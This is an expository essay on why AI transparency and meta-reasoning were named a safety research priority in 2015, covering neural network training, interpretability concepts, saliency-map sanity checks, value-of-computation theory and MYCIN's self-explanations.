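# Transparency and meta-reasoning as a research priority: why the reasoning of advanced AI systems may become hard for humans to inspect

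## The argument of 2015 and the background it needs

In artificial intelligence (AI), transparency is the degree to which a person can find out how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs. Meta-reasoning is reasoning about reasoning, such as deciding whether to think longer about a problem or checking how a conclusion came about. In August 2015 the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures had created, named "transparency and meta-reasoning" as one of four research directions it found promising for AI safety. It did so in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the public write-up of a $1,186,000 grant, and explained why in two sentences of a footnote.

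Those two sentences contain three separate claims:

1. As an AI system grows more capable, people do not necessarily remain able to understand the internal processes that lead to its outputs.
2. People's ability to understand and check the reasoning behind an AI system's predictions and decisions might become more important as such systems play a larger role in society.
3. Researchers who work on making AI more capable may not, by default, give priority to that ability.

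The conclusion is that research on transparency and meta-reasoning deserves its own support. The funder never wrote this out as an inference, but implied it by calling its chosen directions "particularly promising, though with low confidence" in the body of the write-up, and by funding a programme that included such work.

The wording is very modest, since "does not necessarily", "might" and "may" each assert only a possibility. Premise 1, for instance, is compatible with a future in which people understand every advanced system perfectly well, because it denies only that this is guaranteed. The caution was deliberate, as GiveWell thought the field was too young for confident expectations about which directions would turn out to matter. GiveWell's companion overview of the whole subject, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), gives the general rule behind such bets,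 which is that deep uncertainty is a reason to prepare when a risk is plausible and the stakes are extremely large.

Premises this weak are easy to accept, but they show only that the research programme might be worth funding. Establishing that it is a priority takes evidence of how likely each of the three possibilities is and how much depends on it.

### What would count against each premise

Read literally, premise 1 (understanding may not survive growth in capability) is almost impossible to refute. An opponent would have to show that understanding always keeps pace with capability, for example by producing a method that recovers the reasoning of any system, however large or skilled. A single capable system that its makers cannot explain is enough to establish the premise. A stronger and more interesting reading is that understanding tends to shrink as capability grows. Measurements could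 refute this reading by showing that researchers can explain a larger share of what the newest systems do than they could for older, weaker ones.

Premise 2 (understanding may matter more as AI's role grows) could fail if AI's role stopped growing, or if that role grew enormously but people found other ways of knowing when to rely on a system. They might test its outputs, go by its track record, or prove mathematically that it stays within certain limits, all without following its reasoning. If those checks worked as well for a system running a power grid as for one sorting mail, understanding the first system would be no more important than understanding the second.

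Premise 3 (capabilities research may neglect understanding) is a prediction about people and budgets, so it can be checked against the historical record. It would be wrong if the companies and laboratories that build the most capable systems had also put serious effort into making them understandable, for reasons of their own such as finding faults or reassuring customers. If one of these companies employs a team to look inside its systems, the verdict depends partly on whether that team's work counts as ordinary research or as the dedicated kind the funder had in mind.

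Premises 2 and 3 are also in slight tension. If understanding becomes more valuable, developers have more reason to fund it, and the neglect should shrink. Both premises can hold only if much of the benefit goes to people other than the developers, or arrives too late to affect what the developers do now.

Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion depends on an assumption the footnote leaves out, that early funding can produce progress. GiveWell listed the possibility that the research would contribute nothing useful to AI safety as the most significant risk of its grant. In the overview, it also worried that early efforts might become redundant. The staff thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so other people might do the important work later, when the problem was easier to see. They weighed this against the chance that some risks would arrive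 sooner, and the time it takes to build up a research field.

### The advisers behind the footnote

The footnote summarizes views that the funder's advisers held more strongly. One adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, wrote an essay that GiveWell quoted at length. He argued that it should be relatively easy to ensure a good outcome from an AI if its decision-making is transparent, and relatively difficult if it is opaque. He expected transparency to be hard to achieve, especially for systems that reach decisions through long series of computations, each building on the last.

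Steinhardt also gave the example of automated systems that already handled many tasks, including trades on financial markets. He blamed their opacity for problems such as the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. He wrote that people might eventually lose the ability to understand such systems or intervene in them, which could mean a loss of sovereignty if the systems held executive functions in government or the economy. This claim is much stronger than premise 2, because Steinhardt treats losing understanding as one way of losing control.

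The other adviser was Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. GiveWell drew up a list of five research areas from conversations with the two men and from Steinhardt's essay, and "making decisions/conclusions made by machine learning systems easier for humans to understand" was one of the three items that all of these sources supported. Even people this close to the grant did not always list it as a priority, though. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) sets out five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning, and transparency is not one of them.

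### The grant programme

The money came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a young volunteer-run non-profit in Boston, held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists, with no journalists present. According to the programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the entrepreneur Elon Musk spoke in a session on whether an "intelligence explosion", or runaway growth in machine intelligence, was science or fiction. Steinhardt attended, as did Howie Lempel, the Open Philanthropy Project's program officer for global catastrophic risks.

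Galef (2015) then announced an open letter on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. Its signatories, eventually more than 8,000, asked in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) for research on making AI beneficial as well as capable. On 15 January, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015) reported that Musk had given $10 million for a research programme.

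The institute then called for proposals, with about $6 million to spend in a first wave. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) restricted the competition to work on making AI "more robust and/or beneficial" and excluded work whose goal was to make it more capable. The institute wanted research that would "otherwise go unperformed", and held that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor candidate for funding from government science agencies or corporate laboratories. The programme was therefore based on the assumption that ordinary funding leaves safety research undone, months before the footnote appeared. Premise 3 looks like that assumption applied to one topic, and the funder offered no separate evidence for the premise.

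Nearly 300 applicants responded, asking for a total of about $100 million. Lempel reviewed the first-round applications with Amodei's help, and they concluded that a $6 million budget would force the institute to turn away a number of promising proposals. This led the funder to step in, and around May it told the institute to expect at least $1 million more. The funder's representatives attended the review panel's meeting in late June and settled on $1,186,000, which GiveWell described as enough to fund every proposal that the panel considered among the strongest. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists 37 winning teams, about one applicant in eight, who were to share about $7 million. One winner was Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, whose project on making AI systems explain their decisions is cited in the funder's footnote as the example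 of transparency work.

The institute had pressed applicants to keep their budgets small, and GiveWell suspected that this drove away some strong proposals from leading institutions. This may partly explain why deep learning, then at the leading edge of AI research, was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. That weakness in the selection bears on premise 1, because deep learning is the technique behind today's most capable systems and the one whose results are hardest to interpret.

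### Neural networks, weights and training

In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) contrast two traditions of building AI systems. In the tradition inspired by logic, people design both the symbols that express a system's knowledge and the rules for reasoning with them, so other people can read those rules. In the tradition inspired by the brain, which includes deep learning, people design only a method for adjusting the connections in a network.

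A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer below, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. In the version that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe as the most popular, the function replaces any negative sum with zero:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and output = max(0, z)

A unit with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −0.5 computes the sum 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it outputs 0. If the second weight were 0.5, it would output 2.5. Each step in the network is this simple, but the network performs a great many of them, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

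A neural network's weights are the strengths of the connections between its units. They stay fixed after training and, together with the network's layout, determine how it responds to any input. Its activations are the units' outputs for one particular input, so photographs of a dog and a car produce different activations from the same weights. Researchers have to study the weights to understand how a network works in general, and the activations as well to understand what happened on a given occasion.

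Training sets the weights. Suppose the task is to label photographs as showing a house, a car, a person or a pet. The steps, as LeCun and colleagues lay them out, are these:

1. Engineers collect a large set of photographs with the correct labels attached.
2. They run a few photographs through the network, which at first gives useless scores for the four categories.
3. An objective function turns the gap between the scores and the correct labels into a single number, the error E.
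4. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards through the layers and computes, for every weight, how much E would rise or fall if that weight went up by a tiny amount.
5. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers E. In symbols, the new weight is w − η · ∂E/∂w, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.
6. The program repeats this with fresh examples until the average error stops falling. Engineers then test the network on photographs it has not had before.

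LeCun and colleagues compare the weights to "knobs", and already in 2015 a typical system had hundreds of millions of them.

Nobody knows how to write the procedure by hand as a rule over pixels. LeCun and colleagues give the example of a Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf. Two pictures of Samoyeds in different poses and places can differ in nearly every pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background can be nearly identical. The rule would have to group the first pair and separate the second. For decades engineers worked around this by designing feature extractors, programs that picked out useful properties of an image for a simpler system to classify. In a trained network, a feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something. The first layer of an image network typically comes to respond to edges, the second to small arrangements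 of edges, and later layers to parts of objects and then whole objects. LeCun and colleagues call it the key aspect of deep learning that no engineer designs these features. People write the layout of the network, the objective function and the training program, and they choose the data. The procedure that tells a dog from a wolf exists only as values of the weights, and its developers can print out every value and still not know what the procedure is.

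The same holds for text. A language model is a neural network trained to predict words. Bengio and colleagues describe models that fill in missing words in a passage. The models behind current chatbots mostly predict the next word, or fragment of a word, and write by doing this repeatedly. Inside the network, each word becomes a long list of activations, and words with similar uses get similar lists. If the lists for "Tuesday" and "Thursday" are similar, they have similar effects on the network's later computations, so what the model has learned about one day carries over to the other without anyone writing a rule about weekdays.

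Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it correct answers. The system acts, a reward signal indicates whether it has done something good, and training changes the weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of language models now commonly use it after the word-prediction stage. A reward carries little information, only a few bits per attempt by Bengio and colleagues' estimate, and a reward for a correct final answer is the same however the system reached it. Prediction error also measures only the output. Unless developers add another term to the objective, training puts no direct pressure on the intermediate steps to take a form that a person could follow.

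## What it means for a system's reasoning to be transparent

An engineer can print every weight of a trained network, but whether this makes the network transparent depends on what "transparent" means. Lipton (2016) reviewed the machine-learning literature in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* and found that papers often claimed "interpretability" for their models without defining it. He concluded that the term covered several distinct ideas.

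Transparency depends on what a person can find out about a system, so a claim that a system is transparent is incomplete unless we specify the person, their purpose, and the level of description.

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Humphreys (2008) calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to believe the result. Which elements are relevant also depends on the person, since one mathematician may need a step of a proof that another finds too trivial to write down. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that opacity can mean either a property of AI systems or the state of people's knowledge about them. Opacity is easiest to treat as a relation between the two, just as the legibility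 of handwriting depends on both the page and the reader.

People need different information about a system's reasoning depending on their purpose. An applicant contesting a refused loan needs to know which facts led to the refusal, while an engineer looking for a fault needs to know where the computation went wrong.

Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. Weinberg asked how anyone would find turbulence or temperature in the resulting "mountain of computer tape". The record would be complete and correct, but its level of description would make it useless to someone who wants to know why the water is swirling.

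### What transparency is not

Publishing a system's code or weights is not enough to make it transparent. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, criticize the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to know how it works and govern it. Reading the code reveals especially little about how a neural network works, because the training program contains nothing of what the network has learned.

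Predictability is also different from transparency. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) gives the example of a 1978 political model in which a strong economy gets the party in power re-elected. The correlation is fairly robust, so people can use it to predict elections, but it leaves out the process that connects the economy to the vote. Conversely, someone may understand a program well and still be unable to predict its output without running it.

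Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated requirement for every permitted input. An engineer might prove that an insulin pump never delivers more than a set dose per hour without learning why the pump delivered a particular dose at noon.

A company's disclosures about its AI system usually describe the company's conduct and the system's measured behaviour, including things like test results, training data and safety procedures. They could be complete and honest even if nobody at the company could explain any of the system's answers.

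### Where opacity comes from

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems that sort and rank, such as spam filters and credit scores. One is deliberate secrecy, as when a lender hides its scoring formula from applicants. Another is technical illiteracy, as when the lender publishes the formula but applicants cannot understand it. The third is the nature and scale of machine learning. Even the lender's own engineers, with full access to a trained network, cannot translate its calculations into reasons.

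Disclosure and education can address secrecy and technical illiteracy, but they don't help engineers who have all the available information about a system and still can't understand its reasoning. Premise 1 of the 2015 argument concerns this last difficulty: people may not remain able to understand AI systems as these grow more capable.

Humphreys distinguishes opacity that a person might overcome from "essential" opacity, where the person's nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements of a process. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce. But he accepts that if mathematicians found an exact solution to a problem that now needs simulation, the link between model and application would no longer be opaque. Opacity that looks permanent may therefore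 depend on the method used to get the answer.

Creel objects to the emphasis on speed. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer happens too fast to follow, but a programmer can read the log afterwards. Size is a more serious obstacle, since working through a long program line by line could take more than a lifetime. A reader with unlimited time might still not understand how the steps combine to produce the result, or how much each one contributed.

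### Kinds of transparency

Lipton divides the subject into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and explanation after the fact, which gives people other useful information about it. He distinguishes three notions of transparency.

A model has *simulatability* if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs to the prediction in a reasonable time. A person could do this for a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions, if it had five questions but not if it had five thousand. Lipton therefore argues that no type of model is transparent by nature, and notes that a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

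*Decomposability* means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, one question in a decision tree might pick out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. But the apparent meaning of a weight can change with the model's other inputs. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity, presumably because the people most at risk are also the most likely to get the vaccine.

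Lipton applies the term *algorithmic transparency* to the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution. Deep learning had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) draws on Lipton's categories but applies this term to models whose mathematical path from input to output can be inspected. A deep network with public weights would arguably meet this newer definition but not Lipton's.

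Creel's classification covers computer programs in general, including scientific simulations. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. Climate models can lose it when programmers add "kludges", local fixes that make the model run but have no theoretical basis. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey lacked it until they ran the same model through two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that their field had not noticed. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt their data, which nobody could discover by reading the code.

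A system can have one of Creel's three kinds of transparency without having either of the others. She also criticizes simulatability, because following a single path through a program may reveal very little about the whole program, for instance if that path leads straight to an error message.

Machine learning complicates functional transparency because it involves two algorithms, one that trains the network and one that the network learns. Developers usually have functional transparency only about the training algorithm.

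### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

When a model is not transparent, researchers can try to explain its outputs afterwards. They might show a doctor earlier tumours that the model treats as similar to the present one. Or they might use LIME, a method Creel discusses, which queries a diagnostic system from outside and fits a simple linear model to its predictions to give the doctor a rationale for a diagnosis such as "flu". Lipton thinks humans are interpretable only in this after-the-fact sense, because for all we know we make decisions by one process and explain them by another. He warns that such explanations can mislead, as when college admissions officials cite "leadership" or "originality" to explain decisions that often disguise racial or gender discrimination.

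*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that people easily confuse. An explanation is *plausible* if humans find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose developers attach a text generator to a classifier and train the generator on explanations that people wrote. The generator will learn to write similar explanations, but nothing in its training ties them to what the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

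A companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. It lists uses of human explanations, including improving one's own understanding, checking someone else's, assigning blame, and persuading. An unfaithful explanation can persuade, but it defeats the other purposes.

Plausibility and faithfulness may nevertheless improve together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between them across language models. The sample was small, and another language model, GPT-4o, graded the plausibility. A correlation across models also doesn't show that any particular plausible explanation is faithful.

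Measuring how faithfully an explanation reflects a network's reasoning is hard because nobody can observe that reasoning directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests, such as deleting the words an explanation cites and checking whether the answer changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral-style thesis, validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

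### The saliency-map tests

The best-known demonstration that a convincing explanation can be nearly independent of the model comes from image recognition, where saliency maps mark the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the network's score S for a category would change if a pixel's value x changed slightly. For a toy model with S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. Other methods alter the gradient to get cleaner maps. Guided Backpropagation, for instance, sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the layers.

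Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map cannot help anyone debug a model if it stays the same when the model changes. They devised two tests:

- For the model parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. With Inception v3, a network for recognizing objects in photographs, they did this in 17 stages, starting at the output end, until nothing the network had learned was left.
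- For the data test, they shuffled the labels on sets of small images (handwritten digits and items of clothing) and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared their maps with those of networks that had trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and a related method, Guided GradCAM, failed. Their maps did not change in the parameter test, no matter how much of the network the researchers randomized.

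With two further methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the outline of a bird in a photograph stayed recognizable in the maps after several stages of randomization. But the signs of the map values, which mark whether each pixel counted for or against the category, stopped matching those in the original map almost at once. The outline survives because these methods in effect multiply the gradient by the image itself. A background pixel with value 0 gives 0 whatever the gradient is, so the object's shape remains visible even when the network is random.

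Adebayo and colleagues also tried an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. Its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps. A person who sees the outline of a bird next to the label "bird" may easily accept the outline as the network's reason for the label.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that whether a method passes the parameter test depends on the distribution of the images. The researchers built tasks in which each image contained two objects but only one determined the label, so they knew what a good map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks, and the researchers saw no reason in the sanity checks to prefer the plain gradient. They also conceded that in general nobody knows what the "correct" saliency map is.

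Researchers have kept using these tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied them to networks that detect objects, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, describes them as a way of evaluating explanation methods. However, some researchers read too much into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the parameter test on a newer kind of image network and took the low similarity between maps as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". A pass shows only that the map depends on the network's weights, and such a map could still highlight the wrong part of the picture.

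### Three test cases

Suppose a hospital uses a point score to decide where to send pneumonia patients. A patient gets 2 points for being over 65 and 3 points for low blood pressure, and loses 1 point for having asthma. Patients with 5 or more points go to intensive care, and the rest go to an ordinary ward. A 70-year-old with low blood pressure scores 2 + 3 = 5 and goes to intensive care. The same patient with asthma scores 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 and goes to an ordinary ward.

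The score is simulatable because a nurse can add it up in seconds, and decomposable because every item has a plain meaning. The second decision is also easy to explain faithfully, since the patient would have gone to intensive care if not for the asthma. Any doctor would object, because asthma is not a reason to give someone with pneumonia less care.

The doctor cannot tell from the score where the odd weight came from. Lipton describes a real model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. These patients did die less often in the training data, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed such treatment, they would have lost the care that was protecting them. Seeing the full calculation is therefore enough for a patient who wants to know why she is on the ordinary ward, but a hospital deciding whether to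 adopt the score also needs to know how the data was produced.

The second case is an open-weight language model. Its developer publishes every weight, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it and record every activation. If the model has 7 billion weights, producing one fragment of a word takes roughly 7 billion multiplications. A person doing one per second without a break would need about 220 years.

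Faster arithmetic would not make a network's reasoning transparent. Creel describes an observer who uses a network's weights to trace every neuron's response to a new image and predict how the network will classify it. Without further analysis, the observer still does not know why the network succeeded or how much each neuron contributed. Similarly, publishing the language model's weights gives outside researchers something to study, but they still have to work out the algorithm it learned.

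A final example is a chess endgame table, which lists every possible position with only a few pieces left, along with the best move and the result under perfect play. A program builds the table backwards from checkmate. It first marks every checkmate position as lost for the checkmated player. Then it marks a position as won if some move leads to a loss for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a win for the opponent. It repeats this step until it can mark no more positions, and the remaining ones are draws.

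Anyone can understand this procedure, and mathematicians can prove that it gives correct results. A sceptic can check any winning move by looking up every possible reply, and every reply to that, until all the lines end in mate. But a player who wants to know why the king should step to the left learns only that the move wins, because the table contains no plans or principles. The complete tree of moves and replies would be a faithful explanation, but for most positions it would be far too large to read. The table is therefore opaque to a student who wants to learn how to win such endings, even though it gives everything needed to someone who just wants the right move.

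### The sense that the 2015 argument needs

GiveWell's footnote is about people's ability to "understand and check the reasoning" behind an AI system's predictions and decisions, and the argument depends on people being able to do both. People can check the endgame table's moves without understanding them. A plausible but unfaithful explanation makes people feel that they understand a decision, but a check would show that they don't.

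Transparency requires an explanation of the process behind a particular output. A good track record does not supply this, and neither does a proof about the training procedure, but nobody has to be able to redo the arithmetic by hand. In Creel's terms, it requires functional transparency about what the system has learned, plus enough run transparency to apply that knowledge to the case at hand. The explanation has to match the real process at a level a person can follow, and it has to make claims that could turn out to be false. Lipton similarly thought that explanations under the European Union's proposed "right to explanation" would be useful only if they rested on falsifiable propositions and gave people some way to contest those propositions.

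The footnote refers only to "human observers" and does not specify which humans. The standard is much easier to meet if it is enough for a few specialists to check a system's reasoning over several months than if every doctor or official who relies on the system must be able to check it.

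## What meta-reasoning is, and how a system can check itself

GiveWell put "meta-reasoning" in the heading of its 2015 footnote but did not define it, and the wider literature doesn't settle what the word means. Cox and Raja (2011), in *Metareasoning*, the introduction to a collection of papers on the subject, admit that no single definition has won acceptance. People have used the word for at least three activities:

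- **Control of thinking:** a system decides what to think about and when to stop. A chess program does this if it answers an obvious threat at once but spends ten minutes on a possible sacrifice.
- **Self-checking:** a system explains its own conclusions or looks for mistakes in them.
- **Outside examination:** a person or a second system inspects the reasoning of the first.

The footnote mostly supports outside examination, since it is about humans' ability to understand and check an AI system's reasoning. Its example, Veloso's project on systems that explain their decisions, also involves self-checking, because the system supplies the explanation that people examine. The footnote doesn't discuss a system controlling its own thinking. GiveWell valued systems that monitor themselves, but listed them under other headings. "Calibration of uncertainty" covers a system that recognizes when it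 is unsure and asks a human for help, and "robustness to context changes" covers one that recognizes when its models no longer apply.

Control of thinking is nevertheless the sense of meta-reasoning with the longest history in AI, and it was a current topic in 2015. The Future of Life Institute's research priorities recommended work on decisions under limited computing resources "à la Horvitz and Russell", the two researchers most associated with the theory. Stuart Russell's own project in the grant programme had "metareasoning" in its title.

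### Deciding how long to think

Cox and Raja describe an intelligent system in three levels. The ground level consists of actions in the world, such as moves on a chessboard. The object level is reasoning about which action to take, as when a chess program compares possible lines of play. The meta-level is reasoning about that reasoning, such as deciding to examine one line more deeply.

Information flows both ways between the object level and the meta-level. Cox and Raja call the downward direction meta-level control and the upward direction introspective monitoring. Their example of monitoring is Meta-AQUA, a story-understanding program that records how it explains unusual events. In one story, a police dog barks at a suitcase in an airport. The program expects dogs to bark at things that threaten them, so it infers that the suitcase is a threat, but the suitcase turns out to contain drugs.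 Meta-AQUA then uses its record to identify why its explanation failed and sets goals for what to learn.

The three-level scheme is very broad. *Review of Metareasoning*, a review of Cox and Raja's book, points out that the scheme exactly fits how the chess computer Deep Thought chose which positions to search more deeply. It arguably fits database query optimization too. Computer scientists rarely call either one metareasoning, and the reviewer asks what separates them from the work in the book.

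*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the theory of meta-level control to 1968, when J. E. Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they would improve a decision. Good had chess programs in mind. Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general method in the late 1980s.

Suppose a system has several options and an estimate of what each is worth. It can act now, or it can first perform a computation c that may change the estimates. In its simplest form, the value of the computation is

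VOC(c) = E[best estimate after c] − best estimate now − cost of c

where E[…] is the average over the possible results of the computation, weighted by their probabilities. In words, the value of thinking is the improvement you expect in your decision, minus what the thinking costs. The system performs the computation with the highest value, updates its estimates, and repeats this until no computation has a positive value. Then it acts.

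For example, suppose option A is certainly worth 10, while option B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14. B is worth 9 on average, so a system that has to act immediately should choose A and get 10. If it can find out what B is worth, there are two possible results:

- B is worth 14. The system switches to B and gains 4.
- B is worth 4. The system stays with A and gains nothing.

The expected value is therefore ½ × 14 + ½ × 10 = 12 instead of 10. Finding out is worthwhile if it lowers that value by less than 2.

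Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, writes the expected benefit of examining an alternative as

∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, taken over all x above α

where α is the value of the current best option and p(x) is the probability density of the alternative's value after the computation. With α = 10, only the result 14 counts, and the benefit is ½ × (14 − 10) = 2. The formula ignores every result that would leave the decision unchanged. If A were worth 15, learning about B would be worth nothing, however uncertain B was.

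This simple version looks only one computation ahead, which can make a system stop too early. Suppose A is still worth 10, but B is worth 6 for each of two independent tests it passes. B has an even chance of passing each test, so its expected value is 6. Passing one test would raise this to 9, which is still below 10, so a system that considers one test at a time will run neither. But B has a ¼ chance of passing both, which would make it worth 2 more than A, so the two tests together are worth ¼ × 2 = 0.5. If each test reduces the final value by 0.1, the system should run the first and continue only if B passes, for an average reduction of 0.15.

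Later definitions, such as the one in *Learning to select computations* (2017), deal with this by assuming that the system continues in the best possible way after the first computation. Working out the best continuation is usually much harder than looking one step ahead. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the simpler one-step version recommends thinking more, the optimal policy does too, so the simpler version can err only by stopping too early. They also prove that the average number of computations under the optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. If perfect information is worth 2 and each computation costs 0.5, the average is at most 4. An individual run can go on longer, and in some problems its length has no fixed limit, so even an ideal reasoner can occasionally use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth.

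*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) reports that a program using this method soundly beat alpha-beta search, the standard method, at the board game Othello, even though both used the same function for judging positions. Russell's later version won six games out of eight against an alpha-beta program that looked six moves ahead. Eight games are too few to say much about relative playing strength, but the later version searched far less, examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million.

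Delay is often the main drawback of thinking longer. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) gives the example of an automated system in intensive care that must estimate whether a patient has a certain condition before starting a costly treatment. More computing time makes the estimate more precise, but meanwhile the patient is struggling to breathe. The net value of computing rises to a peak and then falls, so the system should stop at the peak even though its estimate could still improve. If the patient suddenly gets worse, the system should switch to a cruder method that gives a usable answer sooner.

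Deciding whether to think also takes time. Horvitz notes that designers have to limit the effort spent at the meta-level, since otherwise the system could reason about whether to reason about whether to reason, without end.

Horvitz's theory also touches on transparency. He lists "clarity of explanation", along with speed and accuracy, among the things that can make a computation valuable to a doctor, and he treats a doctor's inability to understand a recommendation as a drawback. A system built this way could give up some speed for a clearer answer. But the theory has no method for producing clear explanations. Someone would have to supply one first, and without it a system could control its own reasoning very well and still be opaque to its users.

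### Early programs that explained themselves

Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Its medical knowledge was stored as several hundred if-then rules, each with a number for how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain its actions.

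MYCIN's explanations depended on the way it reasoned, which was backwards from a goal:

1. It started with the goal of choosing a treatment and looked for rules whose conclusions would help.
2. Each of those rules had conditions, such as the identity of the bacteria. MYCIN treated every condition as a smaller goal and looked for rules that could settle it.
3. When it needed a fact that the rules could not supply, it asked the doctor.
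4. If the doctor typed WHY instead of answering, MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to use, the conditions it had already established, and what it would conclude if the remaining ones held. Typing WHY again moved up a level, to the rule that needed this conclusion, and so on up to the original goal.
5. If the doctor typed HOW about a conclusion, MYCIN moved down a level and listed the rules that had produced it. The doctor could then ask HOW about each of their conditions.

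For instance, if MYCIN had concluded that a sample came from a sterile part of the body, it would respond to HOW by citing a rule about the body site and collection method, and giving the rule's strength as 0.8 on a scale where 1 is certainty.

Randall Davis developed the repeated WHY questions while working on TEIRESIAS, a program that helped medical experts correct MYCIN's rules. An expert who disagreed with MYCIN's advice could follow the HOW answers to the rule responsible and change it. The program explained its own reasoning so that someone outside it could examine that reasoning, which is the combination the 2015 footnote describes.

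MYCIN's explanations were guaranteed to match its reasoning because the program read them from a record of the rules it had used. A language model instead generates new text when it explains itself, and only experiments can show whether that text matches the process behind its answer.

However, a faithful record of the rules can still leave out the reasons for them. William Clancey discovered this when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule barred MYCIN from recommending the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. A student who asked why could see the rule but not the reason, which is that tetracycline builds up in growing teeth and permanently discolours them. Without that reason, the student couldn't judge when to make an exception, such as for a child with a deadly infection that no other drug would treat.

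The order of a rule's conditions could also hide knowledge. A rule about meningitis checked that the patient was an adult before it checked for alcoholism. The order made no logical difference, but it stopped MYCIN from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. MYCIN had no explicit statement of this purpose, so it could not explain the order. *Explanation* (1980), a chapter on programs that answer WHY and HOW questions, lists the inability to represent such control structures as a limitation.

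In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1983) divides the missing knowledge into structure, strategy and support. Structure is how the facts and hypotheses of a field relate to one another, such as which diseases are kinds of meningitis. Strategy is the plan for what to investigate and in what order. Support is the justification for a rule, such as the effect of tetracycline on teeth. He argues that making all this explicit would help people understand and modify a system.

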